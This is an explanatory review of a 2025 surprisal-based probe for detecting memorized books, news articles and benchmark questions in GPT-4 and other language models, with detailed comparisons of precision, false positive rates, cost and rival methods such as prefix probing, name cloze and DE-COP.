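# Detecting memorized training data in GPT-4 with high-surprisal words

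## How the test works

The companies that build large language models mostly keep their training text secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4's training data only as publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other providers. OpenAI cites competition and safety as its reasons for not giving more detail.

A novelist may suspect that GPT-4 was trained on her books, or a researcher may suspect that the training data contained an exam on which the model later scored well. Neither can search the data or inspect the model's internals. They can only send the model text and read its output.

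*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for memorized text. The test hides a word that is very hard to guess from the words around it, then asks the model to fill the gap. A model that keeps getting such words right has probably memorized the text. The authors call this an information-guided probe. "Surprisal probe" is a plainer name, since the hidden words are chosen by their surprisal, a measure of how hard a word is to predict from its context.

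### Surprisal, memorization and the scores

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts: a word, or part of a word. At any position in a text, a model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Surprisal, which goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, turns the probability of the token that actually stands there into a measure of how unexpected it is:

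I(w) = −log P(w | context)

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7, a one-in-a-hundred token has 4.6, and a one-in-a-million token has 13.8. Some of the thresholds below use the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the surprisal.

Parties to lawsuits, courts and scholars disagree about what "memorization" means, as Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out in *The Files are in the Computer*. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict definition. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes "My phone number is" with exactly those digits, then it has memorized the number. The surprisal probe uses a looser definition, which requires only that the model has stored a specific training text and that someone can recover details of it, even a few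 correct words, from the model's answers.

Memorization is also narrower than membership. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) describes membership inference as deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. A model can train on a text and keep no recoverable trace of it, so the text may have been in the training data even if a surprisal probe finds no sign of memorization.

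Researchers score such tests by running them on texts they think the model has or hasn't memorized. Suppose a tester has 50 passages from famous novels, which the model has presumably memorized, and 50 from books that came out after its training ended. The test flags 40 passages, 32 from the famous novels and 8 from the new books.

- Precision is the share of flagged passages that belong to the memorized class: 32 of 40, or 80%.
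- Recall is the share of the memorized class that the test flags: 32 of 50, or 64%.
- The false positive rate is the share of presumed unseen passages that the test wrongly flags: 8 of 50, or 16%.

Precision depends on the mix of seen and unseen passages. If the sample contains 950 unseen passages instead of 50 and everything else stays the same, the test wrongly flags 152 of them. Precision falls to about 17%, even though the test's error rates are unchanged.

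Ravichander and colleagues care most about avoiding false accusations, so they rank methods by a score that weights precision far more than recall: F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where P is precision, R is recall and β is 0.1. In the invented example, F is 79.8%, almost the same as the precision. A method can therefore miss most memorized texts and still get a high F.

### Two earlier tests

Prefix probing tests for memorized text by giving a model the start of a text and comparing its continuation with the original. Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with open models in *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, using the first 50 tokens of best-selling books published between 1930 and 2010. For the closed models GPT-3.5 and Claude, they instead asked for the first page of a named book. They scored each answer by its longest common subsequence with the original, which is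 the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The models reproduced very long stretches of some books, including *Lolita* and *Gone with the Wind*.

When prefix probing succeeds, it is about as direct as evidence gets, because a model is very unlikely to produce a page of *Lolita* by chance. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the result depends heavily on the length of the prefix. Carlini and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) completed 33% of their test sequences exactly when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. Both percentages are high because the sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the training data, but the difference between them shows the effect of prefix length. Researchers who can run a model themselves still use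 the method, with more care. For example, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested prefixes of between 25 and 800 tokens on a single book. Longer prefixes revealed more memorized text, though many sequences were not extracted at any length tested.

Developers of closed commercial models have reasons to stop them from reciting copyrighted text, and Ravichander and colleagues think it likely that developers now do so through extra training or by filtering the output. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *DE-COP* that models often refuse requests for such text. Other models continue the text fluently but wrongly. Ravichander and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage from George Orwell's *1984*, set in a Tube station, that stopped after the word "sitting". In the novel, the people are sitting "on metal bunks, one above the other". GPT-3.5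 put them on benches along the walls and continued with a story of its own.

Wrong continuations are also hard to score. Any two long pieces of English share many words like "the" and "of" in the same order, so the longest common subsequence is never zero, and researchers have to decide how much overlap is suspicious. Ravichander and colleagues fitted a statistical classifier to set that threshold.

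A model may have memorized a text even if it will not recite it. In a study covered by IBTimes UK in 2026 (*Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies*), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models and extracted up to 90% of copyrighted books in near-verbatim form.

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for recitation by asking the model for a single word. Their test is called the name cloze, after an old term for a fill-in-the-gap exercise. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one character's name and no other named person, place or organization, hid the name, and asked the model for it. In one passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man goes to the farm with his family after heavy rain to plant yams. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo".

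The name cloze is persuasive because the hidden names are hard to guess from the passages alone. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, is right 0.6% of the time, and one author who tried the task using only the passages scored 0%. ChatGPT, then running on an early version of GPT-3.5, got 30% of the hidden names in *1984*, a novel that a later version failed to continue.

The test only works on text that has characters and enough passages that mention just one of them. Chang and colleagues dropped any book with fewer than 100 such passages. The test can't be used on a chemistry question or a news report about interest rates.

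### Context or memory

Ravichander and colleagues keep the gap-filling format but hide any word that is hard enough to guess, rather than a name. They reason that a model can recover a hidden word either from the context or from memory, so if it recovers a word that the context does not reveal, it did so from memory.

To conclude that GPT-4 memorized a word, the test has to show that GPT-4 could not have inferred it from the context. This has to hold for GPT-4 in particular, which has broad knowledge and guesses well. Dividing correct answers into inferred and memorized also leaves out lucky guesses. Most of the test's procedure addresses these two problems.

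### Choosing the words to hide

Calculating surprisal requires probabilities, which the closed model under test (the target model) does not supply. The test therefore uses probabilities from a second model, the reference model. Ideally, the reference model would never have seen the text, because a model that has memorized a passage assigns low surprisal to every word in it. Nobody can guarantee that for every text, so the test uses a small model, since small models memorize less. Carlini and colleagues found that when model size increased tenfold, the share of test sequences that the model reproduced exactly rose by 19 percentage points. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also reports that larger models memorize more.

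The reference model is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). It has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it to predict tokens hidden from a text, 15% of the total. It suits this test unusually well because it uses the context on both sides of a hidden word, while GPT-style models use only what comes before. A word that is hard to predict from the preceding text may be obvious from the rest of the sentence, and BERT's score takes account of that.

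BERT has also memorized some text. Chang and colleagues found that it scored near zero on the name cloze for every leading book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13% of the names right. That novel was in the book collection used to train BERT. In the surprisal probe, such memorization mostly causes missed detections, because BERT gives a memorized word a high probability and the probe then doesn't select that word to hide.

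The authors select words from BERT's scores in two alternative ways:

- **By probability.** The log-likelihood must be below −12. Assuming natural logarithms, that is a probability under about 1 in 163,000. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so it must consider the actual word less than a fifth as likely as one drawn blindly from the whole list.
- **By rank.** More than 2,000 other tokens must be more likely than the actual one.

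The two requirements often pick similar words, but a word can meet one and fail the other. Suppose BERT gives "door" a probability of 99.999% and "gate" 0.0005%. If the text says "gate", its surprisal is 12.2 and it passes on probability. But only one token is more probable, so it falls far short on rank. It should fail, because anyone who suspects that "door" is wrong will try "gate" next. Now suppose thousands of words could fill the gap, each with a probability of around 1 in 5,000. The actual word's surprisal is only 8.5, too low to pass on probability, but it may well pass on rank because more than 2,000 words could be more probable.

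In the examples that Ravichander and colleagues print, selecting by probability gives "loam" in a sentence about a woman resting her head on soft ground. Selecting by rank gives "hexagon" in a sentence where the narrator tells somebody that they are very far from her inner circle. Neither word is a name, and "hexagon" isn't rare, only unexpected in that sentence. For novels, Ravichander and colleagues also run a version that hides character names, much as Chang and colleagues did.

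If a text has more than ten qualifying words, the researchers keep the ten most surprising. They tuned the settings on 1,870 book passages separate from the 8,000 in the main experiment on novels.

BERT may assign a low probability to a word that any larger model could supply from general knowledge, such as "Ouagadougou" in a sentence about the capital of Burkina Faso. If GPT-4 fills in that word correctly, the answer isn't evidence that it memorized the text. The authors therefore add an optional step called the knowledge filter. They ask one or more smaller instruction-following models, such as Mistral or Alpaca-7B, to fill in each gap. They also have a prompt that asks for 100 words that could fit. If a filter model produces the right word, they discard that word from the test. They use the filter for news articles and benchmark questions, where facts about the world matter most.

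### Asking for the words

The paper's example is a sentence in which a stranger taps on the narrator's front door, and the narrator and a man called Jack sit "perfectly still with our radar humming". Most of the words are useless for testing. "Door", for example, is close to certain after "front" and with somebody tapping on it. "Jack" is better because the grammar requires a person, but nothing in the sentence indicates which one. "Radar" is better still because it isn't something that hums in a house, and the word only makes sense as a figure of speech for being on the alert.

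The test uses two probes, one that hides "Jack" and leaves "radar" in place, and one that does the reverse. Hiding one word at a time gives the target model as much context as possible and prevents a wrong guess for one word from affecting the guess for the other.

The prompt tells the model that it has seen the passage in its training data, which is false for the unseen passages used as a control. It then asks for the missing word, specifies a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and requires a guess even if the model is uncertain. Two worked examples follow, adapted from Chang and colleagues, with the answers "Ponyboy" and "Gerty". Benchmark questions get a shorter prompt that only asks for one word to complete the sentence. Requiring a guess makes sense if the aim is to detect weak memories, but because the model can't abstain, some correct answers will be lucky guesses.

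A passage of fiction counts as memorized only if the model recovers at least two hidden words, which reduces false positives from lucky guesses. If a model with no memory of a passage had an independent 5% chance of guessing each of ten hidden words, it would get at least one right about 40% of the time, but at least two only about 9% of the time.

In the radar sentence, "Jack" and "radar" together would trigger a flag, but "radar" alone would not. This seems a little perverse, since "radar" is surely stronger evidence of memorization than "Jack", the sort of name GPT-4 might give when forced to guess, yet the rule gives every hidden word the same weight. The rule also means that a passage with only one surprising word can never be flagged, and that a passage with ten has many more chances to be flagged than a passage with three.

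### What it costs

Each hidden word requires a separate query that includes the whole passage. Ravichander and colleagues put the instructions at 123 tokens and assume answers of 5 tokens, so ten queries on a passage of N tokens use 10 × (N + 123) input tokens and 50 output tokens. Prefix probing instead sends a 50-token opening with a short instruction and gets the rest of the passage back.

They also estimate the cost of DE-COP, the test that Duarte and colleagues developed. It is a multiple-choice quiz: the model has to pick the true passage from a line-up that includes three paraphrases of it. Because models tend to favour particular answer positions, the quiz runs through all 24 possible orders, with four full-length passages each time. For a passage of 512 tokens the formulas give:

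| Test | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal probe, ten hidden words | 6,350 | 50 |
| Prefix probing | 63 | 462 |
| DE-COP | 49,152 | 24 |

The DE-COP figure excludes the cost of writing the paraphrases. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, which narrows the gap between the surprisal probe and prefix probing. But output would have to cost about 15 times as much as input before the surprisal probe was cheaper. The book passages in the experiments are 512 words, not 512 tokens, so the actual costs were somewhat higher.

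Testing a single disputed book costs little with either the surprisal probe or DE-COP. Chang and colleagues give GPT-4's 2023 price as $0.03 per thousand tokens. At that rate, the input for one passage costs 19 cents with the surprisal probe and $1.47 with DE-COP, and a hundred passages from one novel cost about $19 with the probe. The difference adds up over thousands of passages, and Ravichander and colleagues cut the comparison of their test with DE-COP to 600 passages because of the cost.

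## Results on novels and newspaper articles

The main test of the surprisal probe uses BookMIA, a set of book passages that Shi and colleagues compiled in 2023. They took 50 books that ChatGPT seems to have memorized and 50 first published in 2023, and drew 100 random passages of 512 words from each book. The older, popular books serve as text the models have seen, while the 2023 books serve as unseen text because they came out after the models' training data ends. Ravichander and colleagues ran the probe on 8,000 of these passages, just under half of them from the older books.

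They report precision and recall. The false positive rates below follow from those two figures and the mix of passages.

| Model | Test | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Surprisal probe, names | 82.2% | 75.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4 | Surprisal probe, probability | 81.9% | 61.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | Surprisal probe, rank | 82.6% | 63.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4 | Prefix probing | 56.8% | 63.6% | 48.0% |
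| GPT-3.5 | Surprisal probe, names | 83.1% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Surprisal probe, probability | 75.8% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Surprisal probe, rank | 73.5% | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Prefix probing | 53.3% | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | Surprisal probe, names | 75.8% | 29.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | Surprisal probe, probability | 64.9% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | Surprisal probe, rank | 64.4% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
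| Llama-2-70B | Prefix probing | 53.2% | 34.7% | 30.3% |

On GPT-4, a flag from the surprisal probe is right about 82% of the time, whichever kind of word it hides. The figure for prefix probing is 57%, and flagging every passage would give 50%. On GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B (an open-weight model from Meta), the surprisal probe misses most of the older books. With words chosen by probability or rank, it flags only 7% to 12% of their passages, so a negative result on those models means very little.

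The paper also reports an F score of 82.7 for names on GPT-4, the highest in that group. That score can't be right, because F always lies between precision and recall, and both are below 82.7 here. The formula gives 82.1, which would put names slightly behind words chosen by rank. Comparing precision and recall directly is safer than relying on F here.

The recall for names is also somewhat circular. Shi and colleagues' evidence that ChatGPT had memorized the 50 older books came from the name cloze, so another test that hides names was likely to do well on them.

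GPT-4 has also memorized these books unusually well. When Chang and colleagues ran the name cloze on 571 works of fiction, GPT-4 got 24% of the names right in classics from before 1923 and the same share in science fiction and fantasy, but 3% in bestsellers and 2% in English-language fiction from outside the US and UK. For books published before 1928, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of Google results for phrases from the book. If a novelist's work rarely appears online, the surprisal probe should find far fewer than 62% of her passages, even if GPT-4 trained on all of them.

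### Rival tests and larger models

Prefix probing may have done badly partly because Ravichander and colleagues gave the model only the first 50 words of each passage. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, including Ravichander, tried a more thorough version on BookMIA in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). They gave GPT-3.5 half of each passage, sampled 100 continuations, and measured how much of the real text appeared in them.

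They scored the results by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen seen passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Across three versions of GPT-3.5, their method scored between 0.83 and 0.93. However, it uses about 51,000 tokens to test a 512-token passage, compared with about 6,400 for ten surprisal probes, including the probes' instructions.

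The evidence on DE-COP, the multiple-choice quiz, is contradictory. It did poorly when Ravichander and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 with 600 passages. Hallinan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85 on two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, including the version that Ravichander and colleagues tested, but only 0.68 on GPT-3.5 Instruct. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since precision and recall depend on the threshold for flagging a passage and AUC doesn't. Either way, a test of 600 passages on one model is weak evidence for ranking the surprisal probe above DE-COP.

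Ravichander and colleagues found that different methods flag different passages, so running several tests may find more memorized text, but it will also produce more false positives. If the errors of the name and probability versions were unrelated, flagging every passage that either version flags would raise the false positive rate on GPT-4 to about 27%.

In the same study, larger models recovered more hidden words, with Llama-2 70B recovering roughly seven times as many as Llama-2 7B. Larger models may memorize more, but they are also better at guessing from context, and the total number of recovered words doesn't separate the two effects. By contrast, *Remember to Forget* (Zhang, Seminck and Amsili, 2024) ran the name cloze on open models and found no gain from size within a model family. However, most of those models got less than 1% of the names right, so a difference would be hard to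 detect.

### False alarms

When words are chosen by probability, the false positive rate on GPT-4 works out to about 13.5%. About 3,984 of the 8,000 passages are from the older books, and the probe flags 61.8% of them, or 2,462. These make up 81.9% of all flags, so there are about 3,006 flags in total. The remaining 544 fall on the 4,016 passages from 2023.

The observed rate of at least two correct guesses in ten, 13.5%, is far higher than BERT's probabilities would suggest. BERT's threshold for hiding a word was a probability of about 1 in 160,000. If that were also GPT-4's chance of guessing the word without having seen the passage, the chance of at least two correct guesses would be about 45 × (1/160,000)², or roughly two in a billion, since ten words contain 45 possible pairs.

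To produce that many false alarms by guessing ten words independently, GPT-4 would need to get each one right about 6.5% of the time. So words that BERT rates as almost impossible are often merely difficult for GPT-4, which predicts text far better. A few of the 2023 books may also contain text that was online earlier, such as quotations or published extracts, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. BERT is useful for choosing which words to hide, but its probabilities don't measure how likely GPT-4 is to guess them without having memorized the text. To estimate that, a tester needs false positive rates measured on texts that GPT-4 really wasn't trained on.

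At the measured rates, the probe is 4.6 times as likely to flag a passage from the older books as one from the 2023 books. A flag is therefore useful evidence, but precision is much lower when few of the tested texts were in the training data. If an auditor tests 1,000 passages and GPT-4 was trained on only 100 of them, the probe correctly flags 62 of those 100 and wrongly flags about 122 of the other 900. Only 34% of its flags are then correct, compared with 82% on BookMIA.

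Someone who suspects a particular book is in a better position, because she can test a hundred passages from it. At the average rates, she would expect about 62 flags if the book resembles the older group and 13 or 14 if it resembles the newer one. But passages from one book share its style and characters, so their errors are likely to be correlated, and an unseen book with a predictable style might produce far more than 14 flags. The 8,000 passages come from only 100 books, so they are much weaker evidence about how unseen books vary than 8,000 passages from different books would be.

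### Knowing the story but not the passage

A model could also supply a hidden name because it knows the book's story. Ravichander and colleagues show GPT-3.5 correctly filling in "Melkor", "Emma", "Wemmick" and "Arthur". Melkor is the villain of J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, Emma is the title character of a Jane Austen novel, and Wemmick is a lawyer's clerk in *Great Expectations*. The passages leave other names visible, which the original name cloze did not allow. A reader who recognizes Pip and Jaggers knows that the passage comes from *Great Expectations* and can choose from a fairly short list of characters, so a student who had read only a plot summary might get "Wemmick" right.

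Zhang and colleagues raise this objection even against the stricter name cloze. In the English passages, the right answer was the book's main character 29% of the time, so a model that recognized the book and always named that character would score well above GPT-4's average of 7%. In the *Silmarillion* passages they examined, the correct answer was "Melkor" eight times, and ChatGPT never gave it. It wrongly answered "Aragorn" four times. Aragorn is a hero of Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, so ChatGPT had apparently recognized the author and guessed. In the BookMIA example, where the passage was longer and included other names, GPT-3.5 did produce "Melkor". The other names may have made the difference, although a longer passage also gives a model more context for recalling the text.

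Translation can help separate a model's memory of a story from its memory of the wording. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages, including Sesotho and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation. GPT-4o can't have memorized these translations, because they didn't exist when it was trained. It still filled in 6.3% of the hidden names, compared with 19.7% in official translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese and 38.6% in the original English. On books from 2024, the average across all tested models was 1.5%.

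A model can sometimes recover a name without having seen the sentence in that form, but GPT-4o recovers names about six times as often from the original wording, which suggests that most of its success in English depends on that wording. Story knowledge probably contributes more than 6.3%, since GPT-4o reads Sesotho less well than English and the translations are imperfect. The study also confirms that visible names help models identify a book. On average, models identified the title and author of 64% of English passages when a character's name was visible and 34% when it was hidden.

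Knowing the plot helps much less with a word like "loam" or "hexagon" than with a name. The results for words chosen by probability and rank are therefore more persuasive than the results for names, although some of the chosen words are themselves names of characters or places. When the probe switches from names to words chosen by probability, GPT-4's recall falls only from 75% to 62%, so knowledge of the story can't easily explain most of its success. GPT-3.5's recall falls from 47% to 12%. Its knowledge of names may come largely from plot summaries, or it may remember names better because they recur throughout a book. The printed examples are all names and all from GPT-3.5, so they are some of the weaker evidence in the study.

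### Old books against new books

The most serious criticism of BookMIA is that its two groups of books are easy to tell apart without a language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on 80% of the passages to predict which group a passage belongs to, using only how often each word appears in it. On the remaining 20%, it reached an AUC of 91.4%. The best published attack on the same data, which Shi and colleagues ran using GPT-3's token probabilities, had scored 88.0%.

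Some of the classifier's success comes from recognizing characters. If it has learned that passages mentioning a certain detective belong to the older group, it will correctly sort other passages from the same book. Das and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment so that no author appeared in both the training and test passages. The AUC fell to 80.3%, still far above chance. Older and newer books evidently differ in vocabulary, so a method could score well on BookMIA by detecting a book's age.

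The best defense of the surprisal probe is that GPT-4 has to supply the exact missing word, which it can't get from the age of the prose alone. A word-count classifier can tell that a passage looks like a nineteenth-century novel, but it can't produce the word "loam". I think this defense mostly succeeds, so the flaw casts more doubt on the measured accuracy than on the inference that GPT-4 remembers a passage when it correctly fills in a surprising word.

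The accuracy figures may not hold for older books, because the 13.5% false positive rate comes entirely from books published in 2023. A Victorian novel that GPT-4 hasn't seen might contain more odd words for BERT to select, which could make a false positive more likely. Its hidden words might also be easier or harder for GPT-4 to guess than those in a recent thriller. The rate for such a book could be well above or below 13.5%, and the BookMIA results don't show which.

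Detection scores can fall sharply when the texts being compared are better matched. Hallinan and colleagues tested their continuation method on Wikipedia. It scored an AUC of up to 0.84 on GPT-4 when they compared articles written before 2017 with articles written after March 2024, but at most 0.58 when they compared old and new versions of the same articles. The second task is harder partly because the two versions can share a lot of text, but the drop suggests that comparisons between old and new material may overstate how well a method works. Das and colleagues recommend testing on open models whose developers split the data at random into training text and held-out text. On such a model, differences in the books' ages would not distort a surprisal probe's false positive rate.

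### Articles from the Times lawsuit

The evidence on journalism is thinner. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, and one of its exhibits lists 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly memorized. Ravichander and colleagues compared these with 100 CNN articles from 2023, which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 should not have seen. With 100 articles in each group, the published percentages convert directly into counts:

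| Model | Test | Times articles flagged | CNN articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Surprisal probe, rank | 44 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | Surprisal probe, rank, with knowledge filter | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | Surprisal probe, probability | 36 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | Surprisal probe, probability, with knowledge filter | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | Prefix probing | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | Surprisal probe, rank | 23 | 20 |
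| GPT-3.5 | Surprisal probe, rank, with knowledge filter | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Surprisal probe, probability | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | Surprisal probe, probability, with knowledge filter | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prefix probing | 61 | 41 |

The surprisal probe's best result is 44 against 24, for GPT-4 with words chosen by rank. If the two groups were alike, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 trials. But it is the largest gap in eight surprisal comparisons, and adjusting for that raises the probability to as much as 4%. The knowledge filter reduces the counts to 14 and 6. Their ratio is slightly better, but a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. For GPT-3.5, the counts are 23 and 20, which are too close to suggest a real difference between the groups.

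Prefix probing gives the opposite pattern. On GPT-3.5, it separates the two groups about as well as the best surprisal probe does on GPT-4, but on GPT-4 it flags more CNN articles than Times articles. The Times built its exhibit from near-verbatim copies that GPT-4 had produced, but by May 2024 Ravichander and colleagues could no longer get exact copies. If extra training or output filters explain this, the surprisal probe found traces of articles that GPT-4 no longer reproduced, as it was designed to do.

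But the two groups differ in both outlet and year, and either difference could help GPT-4 with the Times articles. Its training data probably included many other Times articles, from which it could have learned the paper's habits of phrasing. The data also covered earlier events far better than the news of 2023. If the hidden word in an older article is the surname of an official involved in a well-known scandal, GPT-4 may have learned the name from other reports. The knowledge filter should remove such words, but the models it uses can recall far fewer facts than GPT-4.

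The Times also chose examples that GPT-4 had allegedly memorized, so even 44% is likely to overstate what the probe would find in an ordinary sample of Times articles. A fairer comparison would use randomly chosen Times articles on similar subjects from just before and just after the end of GPT-4's training data. That would hold the outlet constant and reduce the difference in time, though GPT-4 would still have been trained on more text about the earlier events.

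## Results on benchmark questions

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model's training data contains its questions, because the model may answer from memory. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of all the questions. It will score 68%, eight points more than it would on new questions of the same kind.

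The effect of having test questions in the training data varies a lot between tests. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the tests it planned to report, and found a quarter of the programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Leaving those problems out lowered GPT-4's score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. The search also found 39% of the questions from a practice LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Without them, GPT-4's score rose from 161 to 167, perhaps because those questions were harder than the rest.

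Outsiders can't search GPT-4's training data, and prefix probing is poorly suited to benchmarks because most questions are too short to split into an opening and a continuation. Testing whether the model can guess a single hidden word requires much less text.

### Informative words and surprising words

The main alternative to the surprisal probe on benchmark questions is Testset Slot Guessing, from *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* by Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023). Ravichander and colleagues shorten the name to TS-SLOT. ChatGPT picks the most informative word in a question, and a separate program checks that it is a noun, verb or adjective. The word is then hidden, and the target model has to guess it. For example, the test hides "fortune" in "Where did fortune cookies originate?" Deng and colleagues argue that a model with no memory of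 the question could just as well answer "sweet", "yellow" or "chocolate chip".

I don't find this example convincing. Hardly anyone asks where yellow cookies originated, and anyone who thought about it for a moment would probably guess "fortune" first. Informative words are often predictable from the rest of the question, whereas the surprisal probe selects words that are hard to predict from context.

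A second version of TS-SLOT hides one of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden answer word for word 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. On PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning, neither model exceeded 2%.

The MMLU result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's search, which found only about 0.6% of MMLU questions in GPT-4's training data. That search looked for exact matches of 50-character strings, so it could have missed copies with small differences, but it would have to have missed a great many to explain the result. Some hidden answers may also be easier to guess than they look. One question asks which option is not a "nonstate actor" that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and ChatGPT supplied the missing wrong answer, "Drug traffickers", which is a fairly natural choice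 for such a list.

To validate their test, Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on the MMLU questions, after which it filled nearly 100% of the gaps. But ChatGPT may have seen MMLU before this training, as Ravichander and colleagues point out, so nobody knows how a model that had not seen the questions would have scored.

### Contaminating GPT-3.5 on purpose

Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPQA, a set of difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions written by experts. GPQA came out in 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so the model had probably not seen the questions. They measured how often GPT-3.5 supplied the exact hidden word, fine-tuned it on GPQA, and measured again.

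| Test | Hidden words | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-SLOT | 448 | 38.84% | 88.84% | 2.3 |
| Surprisal probe, probability | 448 | 16.96% | 89.51% | 5.3 |
| Surprisal probe, rank | 448 | 12.28% | 66.07% | 5.4 |
| Surprisal probe, probability, with knowledge filter | 258 | 6.59% | 84.82% | 12.9 |
| Surprisal probe, rank, with knowledge filter | 207 | 7.25% | 78.64% | 10.8 |

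TS-SLOT and the surprisal probe with low-probability words reach similar final accuracies, about 89% and 90%, but their baselines differ. In questions it had presumably never seen, GPT-3.5 already filled 39% of the TS-SLOT gaps, compared with 17% of the low-probability gaps and under 7% once the knowledge filter had removed the easier words.

The starting rate matters because an auditor testing a finished model has only one score and no earlier score to compare it with. A clean model could easily score 40% on TS-SLOT, but 40% on filtered low-probability words is six times the clean rate on GPQA, which makes guessing a much less plausible explanation.

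A low starting rate also makes partial contamination easier to spot. If a model had memorized a tenth of GPQA as firmly as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did, its TS-SLOT rate would rise from 38.8% to about 43.8%, an increase of roughly twice the standard error (the typical size of the random error) for 448 words. With filtered low-probability words, its rate would rise from 6.6% to about 14.4%, an increase of five standard errors despite the smaller sample.

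The knowledge filter also removed most of the correct guesses that had nothing to do with memorizing GPQA. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 correctly guessed 76 of the 448 low-probability words. The filter discarded 190 of the 448 words (42%), including 59 of those 76 (78%), which left only 17.

However, fine-tuning a model directly on a benchmark is close to the heaviest exposure possible. The model trains only on the questions, and no later training overwrites them. In ordinary pretraining, a question might appear once or twice in an enormous amount of other text. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 failed to recover about 15% of the filtered low-probability words, and it would presumably miss far more after such brief exposure. The experiment shows that the surprisal probe can distinguish a heavily contaminated model from a clean one, but not that it can detect light contamination. My example,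 in which a model has memorized a tenth of the questions, assumes that it memorized them as firmly as the fine-tuned model did.

### Searching for real contamination

Ravichander and colleagues then looked for contamination that nobody had planted. They used low-probability words from the test questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Their percentages convert into these counts:

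| Benchmark | Model | All hidden words recovered | Filtered words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | GPT-4 | 24 of 105 | 7 of 51 |
| ARC-Challenge | GPT-3.5 | 26 of 105 | 3 of 50 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-2-70B | 12 of 105 | 1 of 51 |
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-4 | 5 of 104 | 1 of 86 |
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 7 of 104 | 2 of 86 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-2-70B | 1 of 104 | 0 of 86 |

The authors claim only "slight evidence" of contamination for GPT-4 on ARC-Challenge, and say they largely found none on CommonsenseQA. Even the ARC-Challenge claim rests on very few words. GPT-3.5 recovered 6% of the words on ARC-Challenge, about the same as on GPQA before fine-tuning. GPT-4's rate on ARC-Challenge is more than twice as high, but if the two models were equally likely to recover a word, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in three. GPT-4 also knows more science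 than GPT-3.5, which could explain the gap, and the study has no figure for GPT-4 on questions it had never seen.

The two recovered words that the paper prints are weak evidence of memorization, because both are much easier to guess than "loam" in a novel. One is "photosynthesis", the answer to "Which of these is produced during [MASK]?" Respiration, fermentation and combustion would also fit, but anyone who remembers school biology would try photosynthesis early on. The other question asks what to expect if [MASK] is added to Zn, and the answer is HCl. Reacting zinc with hydrochloric acid to make hydrogen is a standard classroom demonstration, and the symbol "Zn" suggests that the missing word is also a chemical formula, so a chemistry student might well guess HCl first. BERT assigned these words high surprisal because it is a small model with little knowledge of chemistry.

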